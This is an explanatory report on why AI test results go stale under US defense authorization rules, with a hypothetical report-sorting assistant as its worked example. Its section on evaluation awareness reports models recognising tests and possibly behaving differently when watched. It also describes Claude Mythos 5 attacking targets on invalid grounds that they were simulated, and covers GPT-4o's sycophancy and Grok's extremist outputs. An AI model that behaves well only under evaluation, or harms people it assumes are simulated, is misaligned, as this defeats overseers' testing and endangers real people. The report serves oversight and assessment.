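# Authorizing AI Models on Stale Evidence: Why Test Results May No Longer Describe the System in Use

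## How a system is tested and authorized

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a senior United States government official's formal acceptance of the risk of running an information system for a stated period. Federal agencies need an ATO before they put a system into service, including a system that contains an AI model. The official who signs it, called the authorizing official, seldom tests anything and bases the decision on an authorization package, a file of documents and test results that other people have compiled.

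Those results describe the system as it was on the day of the test. Afterwards, the supplier may replace the model, an engineer may rewrite its instructions, or users may give it a different kind of material, all while the approval stays in force. Test results become stale evidence when a later change means they no longer support a claim they once supported. Regulators of medical devices and driverless cars face the same problem, as do European lawmakers. This report uses the United States Department of Defense (DoD) as its main case because the DoD has published its rules in unusual detail.

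### The Risk Management Framework

Every ATO comes out of the Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, wrote for government information systems of all kinds. In the 2018 edition of NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, the agency called the process "technology neutral": a remote temperature sensor, a weapon and a hospital network all go through the same steps, and only the safeguards differ. DoD (2022) made the framework binding on its own systems through Instruction 8510.01. That instruction still governs. It appears in DoW CIO's *Library* of current policy, and CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, which a Pentagon-sponsored information center maintains, shows no replacement up to August 2026. ("DoW" stands for Department of War,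 a second name that the department adopted in autumn 2025.)

A "control" is the framework's term for a safeguard, which can be a technology, such as encryption, or a rule about who may log in. The steps are as follows.

1. Prepare. The organization names the people responsible and decides how much risk it will tolerate. The authorizing official draws the authorization boundary, the line around everything the approval will cover.
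2. Categorize. The system's owner rates the harm that would follow if someone stole the system's information, tampered with it or cut off access to it.
3. Select. The owner picks controls to match that rating. NIST's catalog has more than 1,000, and several hundred apply to a typical military system.
4. Implement. Engineers put the controls in place and write down how they did it.
5. Assess. An assessor checks that the controls work as intended and writes a report. The owner drafts a plan for fixing whatever the assessor found wanting.
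6. Authorize. The authorizing official weighs the risk that remains and approves the system, approves it with conditions, or refuses.
7. Monitor. The owner's team goes on checking the controls, at least once a year, and tells the official about changes to the system and its surroundings. This regular checking after approval is continuous monitoring.

Nearly all of this work concerns keeping unauthorized people from reading data, altering it or blocking access to it. Little of it addresses how well the system does its job.

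NIST's glossary defines an authorizing official as someone with authority to "formally assume responsibility" for running a system at an acceptable level of risk to the agency's mission, its assets and individuals. Under DoD's instruction, only government personnel can hold the role. They can delegate much of the surrounding work to deputies, but not the decision itself, and they can downgrade or revoke an authorization at any time if the risk warrants it. Where the risk is high or very high, the organization's chief information officer must also record agreement or disagreement before the official issues the ATO. DoD wants authorizing officials to come from the senior ranks of the organizations that will use the systems, and not only from IT offices, so that the person signing weighs both mission needs and security.

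That person receives at least four documents: the security plan, the security assessment report, the plans for fixing known weaknesses, and the authorization decision document. The federal definition that NIST reproduces adds an executive summary and two privacy documents. Neither list has an item for how well the system performs its task, though the assessment report may cover some of this because DoD expects it to include results from developers' tests and operational testing.

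### From the test to the signature

Carroll (2026) searched public and internal government repositories and found no data on how long the process takes, either as a whole or for any single stage. Carroll's policy brief, *Outpaced*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, relies instead on official documents, testimony and the experience of officials, program managers and contractors. It is skewed towards commercial newcomers, which have the most difficulty with the process.

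A team first chooses a configuration, which for an AI system means the model plus its prompts, tools, data sources, safeguards, settings and hosting. The team tests it and writes up the package. An assessor then reviews the documents, interviews the engineers and checks that the system matches its description. This assessment takes about a month in the hypothetical drone program that Carroll follows through the process. The package then goes into the official's queue.

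That queue can be very long, because an authorizing official may have hundreds of systems and a handful of staff. One program at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, faced a backlog of more than a year, and a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 authorization projects found timelines of up to 36 months. These are bad cases, and there is no official data on how common they are. An official who finds a document missing can send the package back, and the wait starts again. Carroll points out that the package may no longer be accurate by the time it reaches the front. Material the team borrows can also go out of date. A system that runs on an already approved cloud service inherits some of that service's controls, and the team often copies the cloud provider's assessment into the package by hand. That copy doesn't change when the provider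 is reassessed.

An ATO can last up to three years. Many are shorter, because few programs satisfy enough controls to make an official comfortable for that long, and because a program with only one year of funding may get only a one-year authorization. Officials tend to review the system again when the term ends. Katie Arrington, then the department's acting chief information officer, said an ATO is "like a snapshot in time" (quoted in Carroll). A "significant" change is supposed to trigger an earlier review, but Carroll finds no precise definition of "significant". The department is also trying to speed up the process through continuous authorization for some software teams and schemes such as the Army's Project Gatekeeper. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Gatekeeper launched in October 2026.

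If a package waits a year and the official then grants the full three years, every step has followed the rules, but in the last weeks of that authorization the approval is based on test results that are four years old.

### Where the model goes

In July 2025 the department's chief information officer explained how AI fits into this process in the *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025). The guide divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure layer, which is the servers or cloud service that run the model and surround it with access controls and security monitoring. Only the infrastructure layer needs an ATO.

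This follows from a rule that isn't specific to AI, though it may seem odd when the model is the reason anyone wants the system. Under the 2022 instruction, only whole systems need authorizations. Anything smaller, such as a router, a firewall or a software product, goes through a lighter process called "Assess Only", which DoD describes in *ATO 101*, a pamphlet for small businesses. An approved assessor determines how much risk the product brings, engineers apply the relevant security controls, the results go into the larger system's package, and monitoring continues afterward. For software, the assessment consists of checking its settings against standard secure ones, scanning for vulnerabilities, and checking whether known vulnerabilities have been addressed.

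A model goes through the same process. Its developers or the cybersecurity team assemble a software bill of materials (an inventory of its components), check that nobody has tampered with the model, review its code and investigate where it and its training data came from. They add this evidence to the infrastructure's package, and the authorizing official makes one decision about the whole. The procedure is the same whether the model runs in a cloud, on a local server or inside a weapon. It differs for small devices in the field that have themselves gone through Assess Only. In that case, the model's evidence and the device's evidence both go into the package of the system they belong to.

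There is a good case for this approach, because the same model can serve in dozens of systems, and most of what an attacker could do with it depends on the host system: who can reach the model, what data it can access, and what it can send out. A separate ATO for every model would also lengthen queues that are already too long. But the comparison with a router works better for security than for function. A router that passes its checks will carry traffic much as the last one did, while a model makes judgments that people act on, and two models with equally clean security scans may make quite different judgments.

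That matters most when someone adds a model to a system already in service. Under the guide, this will "typically not require a new system authorization". The cybersecurity team must still determine that the model brings no unacceptable cybersecurity risk, and should scan for vulnerabilities each time. The authorizing official makes the final call on whether a new decision is needed, and should issue a new authorization if the system's "risk posture" has changed.

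Such additions have become ordinary, as the Pentagon's own chatbot portal shows. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined the list of tools approved for unclassified work after months of security testing.

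For any addition like this, the team's required check covers cybersecurity. Under a narrow reading of the rule, a model that is as secure as its predecessor but worse at the work could be added without a new decision. DoD has left it to the official to decide whether to read "risk posture" more broadly and count the worse performance as a risk.

### Security evidence and performance evidence

So an AI system arrives at authorization with two bodies of evidence behind it, and different people produce them for different reasons.

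Security evidence comes from the Risk Management Framework and covers attack and exposure. Performance evidence comes from test and evaluation, which means testing a system and judging from the results whether it does its job acceptably. The 2022 instruction on authorization refers "user or functionality testing" to DoD Instruction 5000.89, which governs test and evaluation. It requires programs to give the authorizing official their test results, but names only cybersecurity results.

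The AI guide also keeps the two apart. DoD set no performance expectations in it and referred readers to the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) publishes, and to whatever each military organization has decided for its own uses. CDAO has since become the Super Intelligence Office, as *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports. Its *Risk Management* page for organizations preparing to use AI is a small sign of the same habit. Five of the page's six self-assessment questions are about security, and the sixth is about who the authorizing official is. None is about how often the model may be wrong. One page of a longer checklist proves little, but it shows what people have in mind when they connect AI risk with authorization.

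The package includes both bodies of evidence. Under DoD's guide, the developers and the cybersecurity team add the model's test results to it once training is finished. If a scan finds serious weaknesses and administrators change the infrastructure to fix them before anyone signs, the AI team needs to retest the model in case the fix has harmed it. For a model added to a running system, the list of what goes in the package is shorter and covers the model's source, its training background, the scan results and the cybersecurity test results. That list doesn't mention accuracy, although elsewhere the guide asks for "T&E results" without saying which kind.

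DoD says the official is not accountable for how well the model performs, but that the performance figures "should inform risk decisions".

This is hard to interpret, because the risk an official accepts by signing includes risk to the mission, and a tool that fails at its task endangers the mission even if no one has broken into it. The most sensible reading is probably that the testers and the organization that wants the tool are responsible for deciding whether a score is good enough, while the authorizing official takes the score as given and is responsible for running the system on that basis. That is a reasonable use of people's expertise, since few assessors would improve matters by second-guessing a model's error rate. Carroll reports that they already struggle with established technology such as cloud services, and argues that judging a model takes very different skills from completing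 a compliance package.

But the arrangement works only while the score remains accurate, and an authorizing official has little reason to recheck it. According to Carroll, these officials answer to a chief information officer under a law that emphasizes preventing breaches. DoD noted in the guide that someone would "likely" still have to set the thresholds for acceptable model performance and decide how often to check it.

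### An assistant that sorts reports

In a hypothetical example, a military headquarters receives a steady flow of written reports from its units. Some need attention at once, but most can wait. The headquarters wants an AI assistant to mark each report urgent or routine as it arrives, so that the duty staff can read the urgent ones first.

In January, testers run the assistant on 1,000 past reports. Experienced staff have already gone through them and agreed that 200 are urgent and 800 routine. The assistant does this:

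| | Marked urgent | Marked routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent reports | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Routine reports | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The assistant catches 180 of the 200 urgent reports, a sensitivity of 90%. It wrongly flags 40 of the 800 routine ones, a false-positive rate of 5%. The duty staff would first see the 220 reports flagged as urgent, of which 180, or about 82%, are urgent. That percentage depends on the mix of reports as well as on the assistant, and it applies when one report in five is urgent.

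The headquarters judges the model's performance and decides that missing one urgent report in ten is tolerable, because staff will still read the routine pile later in the day. Meanwhile, engineers document the security controls on the servers, an assessor checks them, and the model goes through Assess Only. A single package then combines the security plan and assessment for the infrastructure, the bill of materials and scan results for the model, and the table of January results.

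The package sits in a queue until June, when the authorizing official reads it, finds the security risk acceptable, notes the 90% and the 5%, and signs. The assistant then becomes a fielded system, meaning a configuration in use with real users and inputs. By then its test results are five months old. If the authorization runs for the full three years, the results will be almost three and a half years old when it expires.

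## What makes evidence stale

A test result helps an authorizing official only if it supports a claim about the system. That claim is nearly always that a particular configuration, on particular inputs, fails no more often than a stated rate. For the assistant that sorts reports, the configuration is the model together with the instructions, settings and servers it had in January. The inputs are reports like the 1,000 in the test. The failure that matters most to the headquarters is an urgent report marked routine, which happened 20 times in 200.

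The January test missed 20 of 200 urgent reports, a rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to about 15%. Another 200 urgent reports from the same source could easily have produced 15 misses, or 26. Strictly, the test supports only the claim that the January configuration misses no more than about 15% of urgent reports like those in the January test. An official who reads "90%" in June has to look elsewhere in the package for the uncertainty, the configuration tested, and the type of reports used.

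### Stale and unrepresentative evidence

Suppose an engineer rewrites the assistant's instructions in July. The January results now describe a system that the headquarters no longer runs. (METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, took care over this in its summary on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. METR dated its observations to September 23, almost seven weeks before the model came out, and identified the version it had tested as an early snapshot.)

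Or suppose the assistant stays the same, but in August the units begin dictating their reports. The transcripts are full of half-finished sentences, unlike anything in the January test.

The claim can also lose its support when neither the assistant nor the reports change. For example, someone might learn in September that the supplier had trained the model on 150 of the 200 urgent reports in the test, including their labels. The arithmetic in the January table would still be correct, but the table would provide very little evidence of how the model performs on reports outside its training data.

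The rewritten instructions and the dictated reports make the January results stale, because each change came after the test and removed support the results once gave. The leaked test reports make the results unrepresentative, meaning that they never described the system's behavior in use, even on the day of the test, though nobody knew this until eight months later.

A stale test and a leaked test look much alike to the official, since either way a signed approval rests on a number that nobody should rely on. But testing more often fixes only staleness. If the headquarters reruns a stale test on the current assistant with current reports, it has good evidence again. Rerunning the leaked test will probably produce 90% again, which is worse than useless because the recent date will reassure people.

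Some discoveries show that a test result is stale as evidence for one claim and was never representative for another, so evaluators have to specify the claim before they can say which problem the result has. Suppose researchers publish a phrase that, when hidden in a report, makes models of this type mark the report routine. The weakness was already there in January. If the claim was that the assistant resists tampering, the January test never supported it, because nobody had tampered with the test reports. If the claim was about the miss rate on reports the headquarters receives, the test did support it until an adversary read the paper and started using the phrase.

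### Tests that never matched use

The US Air Force has long had a way to guard against unrepresentative evidence. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), from a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force, describes how the service splits its testing in two. Developmental testing checks whether equipment meets its technical specification. Operational testing then checks whether representative personnel can carry out the mission with it, in conditions as close as possible to those of combat.

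The study's committee did not think this division would work for AI, calling it "a certainty" that models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. In its example, a model mislabels an object it never saw in training, and someone then uses the label when deciding what to strike. Test data often come from the same collection as the training data and so have the same gaps, which means a model can score well and still fail in conditions the data don't cover. The committee also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way of testing AI. The few examples it knew of, such as the imagery program Project Maven, were additions to larger programs already in the field.

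An unrepresentative test may look sound for months, because a rare case can take a long time to turn up. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports a data scientist's account of a system that tried to detect certain illnesses from people's steps. It did well in testing, but once in use it could not interpret how a rare illness affected one person's movement. The developers at first blamed the device sending the data. The system could have failed this way even if nothing had changed since the test.

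### When the model suspects a test

A test can also differ from real use because the model can tell that it is being tested. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a system's ability to recognize when someone is testing it. The model may say that it recognizes the test, or researchers may be able to detect this only by inspecting its internal workings. The post also defines evaluation invariance as how similarly a model behaves whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model can be high in both, in which case its awareness does not distort the test results.

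In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases in one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report on that work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), repeats the number.

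It is easy to read too much into this. Considering a possibility is not the same as believing it, and believing it is not the same as acting on it. A little algebra helps to show what is missing. Let *q* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, and *r* the share of real tasks in which it does. Let *a* be the rate at which it misbehaves when it suspects a test, and *b* the rate when it doesn't, and assume that those two rates are the same in testing as in use. Then:

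misbehavior in the test = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

misbehavior in use = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

use minus test = (*q* − *r*)(*b* − *a*)

The difference disappears if the model is just as suspicious during real work, or if its suspicion doesn't affect what it does. AISI's 96% is evidence only about *q*, and probably overstates it, because the figure measures how often the model considers whether it is being tested, not how often it suspects that it is.

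Suppose *q* is 96% anyway, and the model misbehaves 1% of the time when it is suspicious and 10% of the time when it is not. If it is suspicious in only a fifth of its real work, it would misbehave about 1.4% of the time in the test and 8.2% of the time in use. If it instead misbehaves 1% of the time whether or not it is suspicious, both rates would be 1%. A *q* of 96% is compatible with both cases and makes them hard to tell apart, because the model would be unsuspicious in only 40 of 1,000 test runs, and those 40 may be unusual in other ways.

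Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used a measure that comes closer to behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model had made. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts scored that high, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. This is evidence that awareness affects what the model does. But cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size, and an official would need both to correct a test score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, among the limitations of its assessment, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

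AISI and Anthropic both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared after a security incident in July 2026. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Improvements from training should carry over into use, but good behavior that depends on knowing about the test might not.

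*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of the July incident, recommends against excusing a model's attack in a test on the grounds that the model thought its victim was simulated. In replays of the original test, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation while a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

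This probably matters less for the assistant's 90% score, since a model that is already trying to sort reports correctly has little room to try harder. It matters more for claims about conduct, such as that a model won't work around a restriction or won't send data where it shouldn't. A conduct test run yesterday has the same defect as one run last year, and the defect may be worse if the supplier's newest model is better at recognizing tests than the model it replaced.

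### What practitioners see change

The study behind the medical case is mainly about change over time. Brecker and colleagues held 25 interviews with 26 people between August and November 2022, and published the results three years later. Fourteen of the interviewees were technical specialists in industry, eight were researchers at other institutions, and four assessed AI systems as auditors or in similar roles. The team labeled 529 passages in the transcripts, grouped and regrouped the labels, and identified three origins of change.

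Change by accident happens without anyone intending it, for example when customers' habits shift, someone replaces the hardware, or a hidden flaw in the data begins to matter. Change by update happens when people retrain the system, extend it or give it new data. Change by design happens when a system keeps learning while in use. That was uncommon in 2022, when most systems learned only if someone gave them new data.

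This scheme sorts changes by whether anyone intended them, which helps identify who could have warned the official. An engineer who makes an update can send a notice, but nobody sends one when customers' habits shift. The scheme is less useful for deciding what to do with an old result, because "accident" includes both changes in the world after the test, which make evidence stale, and flaws in the data before the test, which make evidence unrepresentative.

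Brecker and colleagues draw eight implications for assessment from their interviews. Several concern how hard it is to judge a change. Assessors struggle to separate wanted from unwanted changes, can't foresee which new data will alter a system's decisions, and often can't see inside the system well enough to find out afterwards. Interviewees also said that testing only the part that changed is often not enough, because new training data can affect behavior anywhere. Full retests are expensive and slow, so some organizations avoid retraining. This keeps the system's configuration fixed, but its inputs still change.

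Brecker and colleagues advise against a fixed validity period, such as three years, that ignores the particular system. They also advise against the usual accompanying rule that a certificate holds as long as nobody has substantially changed the system. They reason that an AI system's performance also depends on its inputs and surroundings, and one machine-learning engineer could not think of "a single use case where the data basis would never change". An ATO has nearly the same structure, and when officials grant less than the full three years, they do so mostly for reasons unrelated to how fast the inputs are changing.

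The study doesn't measure how often or how quickly results go stale. It records what a small group of interviewees had noticed and worried about. Of the 25 interviews, 22 were in German, and the last took place in the month ChatGPT appeared. Many of the examples involve organizations retraining models on their own data, whereas a military headquarters in 2026 may well be using a general-purpose model that a supplier trains. But the argument about inputs doesn't depend on who trained the model, and it has held up better than the study's other arguments.

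### Whether evidence decays with age

If no single shelf life suits every result, perhaps each result has its own rate of decay. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose a formula. They start from the confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the available evidence justifies a decision. If nobody collects new evidence, that confidence falls over time:

confidence at time *t* ≈ *C* × e^(−λ(*t* − *t*₀))

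Here *C* is the confidence at the time of the test, *t*₀, and λ (lambda) is the rate of decay, which differs from system to system. The decision also has a threshold, τ (tau), below which the evidence no longer justifies it. Setting the two equal gives the length of time for which the evidence is good enough:

*t* − *t*₀ = ln(*C*/τ) / λ

With a starting confidence of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.80, the logarithm is about 0.17. The evidence then lasts about 17 months if λ is 0.01 a month, but less than three and a half months if λ is 0.05. Srivastava and Sah think a simple, stable classifier in a steady environment might keep its approval for years, while an AI agent in a shifting market might need a new one within weeks. They conclude that organizations should schedule reassessments based on measured rates of decay rather than at fixed intervals.

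An official with hundreds of systems could use this, since it would give each of them a due date. But somebody would have to measure λ, and the formula itself is shaky. Srivastava and Sah say in a footnote that they chose the exponential as an illustration and did not derive it, and that real decay is often sudden and does not always run in one direction. (There is also a smaller mismatch. The formula sinks towards zero, while elsewhere in the paper confidence settles at whatever level the decision would have with no evidence at all.)

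Sudden changes are a bigger problem for a smooth decay curve than their place in a footnote suggests. Suppose the supplier replaces the assistant's model on September 1. On August 31, the January results are about as good as they ever were, provided the reports haven't changed. The next day, they support very little. A smooth curve would be too pessimistic for the first eight months and too optimistic after that, and no value of λ fixes both errors.

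The same curve better describes the official's uncertainty. Suppose that changes big enough to invalidate the January results occur at random, once a year on average, and that nobody tells the official about them. The chance that none has happened after *t* months is e^(−*t*/12), which is 66% in June, when the official signs, and 3% when the authorization expires three years later. On this reading, the evidence is either valid or invalid at any given time, rather than gradually fading, and the official is less and less likely to be right in assuming it is still valid.

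The once-a-year rate is invented, and suppliers don't release models at random, but this version shows that a test's age stands in for the chance that someone has replaced the model since. If the engineers can tell the official whether anyone has, the official doesn't need to estimate that chance from the test date. For the configuration, a good change record is therefore more useful than any decay formula. Changes in the inputs are harder to track because the engineers may not have noticed that the reports are different, so the age of a result is still a crude but reasonable basis for suspicion.

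### Hard cases

Suppose a second headquarters adopts the assistant with the same model, instructions and settings. The January results are unaffected for the first headquarters, but they are unrepresentative for the second, because the tests never covered its reports. That would be true even if the testers had finished that morning. Brecker and colleagues reach a similar view by different reasoning. They think a certificate probably carries over to a similar setting, and that otherwise it should state its limits. If the new users instead join the first headquarters, and write their reports differently from the people they replaced, the January results become stale. Both cases involve the same model and new users, but only in the second is the claim about the headquarters that was tested.

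If the supplier replaces the model with one that scores better, the January results become stale because they describe the old model. This doesn't imply that the system got worse. A higher score on the supplier's general benchmark is weak evidence of how the new model handles urgent reports from military units. Rerunning the 1,000 January reports gives much stronger evidence, but a lower total of missed reports can still include new mistakes. For example, the new model might miss 10 urgent reports where the old one missed 20. It may have caught 16 of those 20 but missed six that the old model caught. If those six are all about contaminated water, for instance, the duty staff have learned to watch for the wrong mistakes.

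Evidence can be stale even when the result is still accurate. If the supplier replaces the model in July and nobody tests the new one, it may by coincidence also miss exactly 10% of urgent reports. The number in the package is then correct, but the evidence is stale because the January test gave no reason to expect that number from the new model. Nobody at the headquarters could tell whether the miss rate had stayed the same or risen.

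Srivastava and Sah describe two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model, each reporting 94% accuracy on its own patients. One introduced the model at random so that it could compare results with earlier practice. It also logs each time a clinician overrides the model, watches for drift and keeps records that an outsider could audit. The other has only the accuracy figure. If that figure still holds at both hospitals a year later, only the first will be able to show it.

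How well old test results support the use of a changed system is a matter of degree. Engineers change things constantly, and if every change made the evidence stale, no system would have current evidence for more than a few days. A test of one configuration is still some evidence about a very similar one, and how strong that evidence is depends on whether anybody can explain why the difference shouldn't affect the failure rate. If an engineer has corrected a spelling mistake on the duty staff's screen, and can show that the model and its instructions are unchanged, the January results still apply. A rewritten instruction needs more than an explanation, perhaps a rerun of the test on a few hundred of the January reports. If the model is new, the headquarters has to repeat the whole test.

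## How a model changes after it is tested

The headquarters will repeat a test only if it knows the assistant has changed. It knows about the changes its own engineers make, such as a rewritten instruction. It may know about a supplier's changes if the supplier announces them and somebody reads the announcement. But suppliers also make changes they consider too small to announce, and their software sometimes develops faults they don't notice.

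### New weights under the same name

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output. When a supplier improves a model, it changes those numbers and often keeps the product's name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that after GPT-4o was added to ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year, all called GPT-4o. At that pace, a model authorized for three years would receive about 15 major updates during that period.

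OpenAI began rolling out one update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, a pattern known as sycophancy. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed a problem. That night it edited the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message), and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

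The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

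For an authorizing official, the failure of OpenAI's checks is more worrying than the flattery. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It also didn't proactively announce the update, which it expected to be fairly subtle. A customer who relied on OpenAI's notices would have had no warning, and the test results would have reassured anyone who asked for them. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

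The same thing can happen to organizations that reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested ChatGPT-5 through its API in early October 2025 and compared the results with mid-August results from the SpiralBench benchmark. Harmful behaviors outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but by October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o gave roughly the same results both times, so a difference in procedure probably doesn't explain the reversal. The change was an improvement, but it meant that customers could no longer rely on the August results.

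### Lost ability or changed habits

Such changes first drew wide attention when Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked GPT-4 to work out step by step whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, was prime or composite. The March version was right 84.0% of the time and the June version 51.1%. On a second arithmetic task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. The older GPT-3.5 improved on both tasks. The June version of GPT-4 had largely stopped showing its working, and its average answer to the prime-number questions shrank from 638 characters to four.

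Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that people had misread the paper. The paper's first version had tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March model called nearly every number prime, while the June model called nearly every number composite. In their view, neither model could test for primes, and the update had only switched the default guess. They distinguish between a model's capabilities, which come from months of expensive pre-training, and its behavior, which suppliers regularly adjust by fine-tuning (cheaper further training). A change in behavior needn't mean that the model has lost an ability.

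Chen and colleagues' revised version includes composite numbers and the gap remains, but this answers only part of the objection. They drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of these have a factor below 30, which makes them easy to identify, and Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately left them out. A model that rules out the easy cases and guesses "prime" for the rest would do well on the revised test. So the June version did get worse at a mostly easy task with that prompt, but the result is poor evidence about deeper mathematical ability.

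Random variation doesn't explain the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version the same questions twice, its answers disagreed in only 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Between March and June, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers to the second arithmetic task changed. However, an earlier project, ChatLog, tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found mostly shifts under 5%, so very large changes may be confined to particular tasks and prompts.

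If the model puts an urgent report in the routine pile, the headquarters misses it, whether the model can no longer recognize urgency or has merely stopped following the instruction to check for it. The January results describe a model working under particular instructions, so a change in how it responds to them is enough to make the results stale. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist who had built data interfaces on GPT, said that people come to trust a certain behavior, it changes without their knowledge, and the application built on it starts to go wrong. The cause of the miss does matter for the repair, because an engineer may be able to restore a behavior by rewriting the prompt, but a lost ability requires a different model.

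Claims about a model's conduct are mostly claims about what it tends to do. A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, because fine-tuning can suppress an ability without removing it. If an update weakens the refusals, users gain access to that ability even though the model has learned nothing new.

### Fine-tuning and compression

The headquarters can also change the weights itself. It might fine-tune the model on its own past reports to teach it the units' abbreviations, or compress the model so it runs on fewer processors.

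Both alter a table of weights, *W*, by some amount Δ*W*. Each layer of the network multiplies its input *h* by *W* and applies a function *f*, so its output is *y* = *f*(*Wh*). For small changes, the output shifts by approximately

Δ*y* ≈ *f*′(*Wh*) ⊙ (*W*Δ*h* + Δ*W* *h*)

where Δ*h* is the change in the layer's input and ⊙ means multiplying item by item. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this relation to show why keeping Δ*W* small doesn't guarantee that a model stays safe. Even a layer whose own weights have hardly moved can produce a very different output if its input has shifted, because of the term *W*Δ*h*. Holding the inputs steady on a reference set of examples isn't enough either, since other examples will produce different inputs and Δ*W* will act on those. An engineer who tells the official that the fine-tuning was light has therefore given little reason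 to trust the January results.

Compression usually means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the original weights have to be rounded. If the available values are 0.1 apart, 0.23 becomes 0.2. This rounding will rarely change how the assistant classifies a plainly urgent report, but it can change the classification of a borderline one. The assistant may therefore make different mistakes even if its total accuracy stays the same.

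A rounding difference can change a model's output even when nobody has compressed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a problem the company found in December 2024. Its models calculated the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) at 16-bit precision, but software for Google's AI chips converted some of the operations to 32-bit. The two sets of operations could then produce different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration altogether. Anthropic added a workaround, removed it eight months later, and came to regret removing it.

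### Edited prompts and settings

A few lines of text can change how a chatbot behaves, as happened with Grok, which xAI runs on the social network X. According to xAI's statement in VentureBeat, somebody made an unauthorized edit at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the edit bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised tighter checks and began publishing its system prompts.

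In early July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate (Fortune, 2025). In a New York Times test reported by The Decoder, the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by July 11, though its answers still leaned left on subjects such as abortion.

In a separate accident the same week, on the night of July 7, xAI updated some code that feeds into Grok. The update brought back old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI had been publishing its prompts since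 May, but a published prompt is of limited help if other code can add instructions to it.

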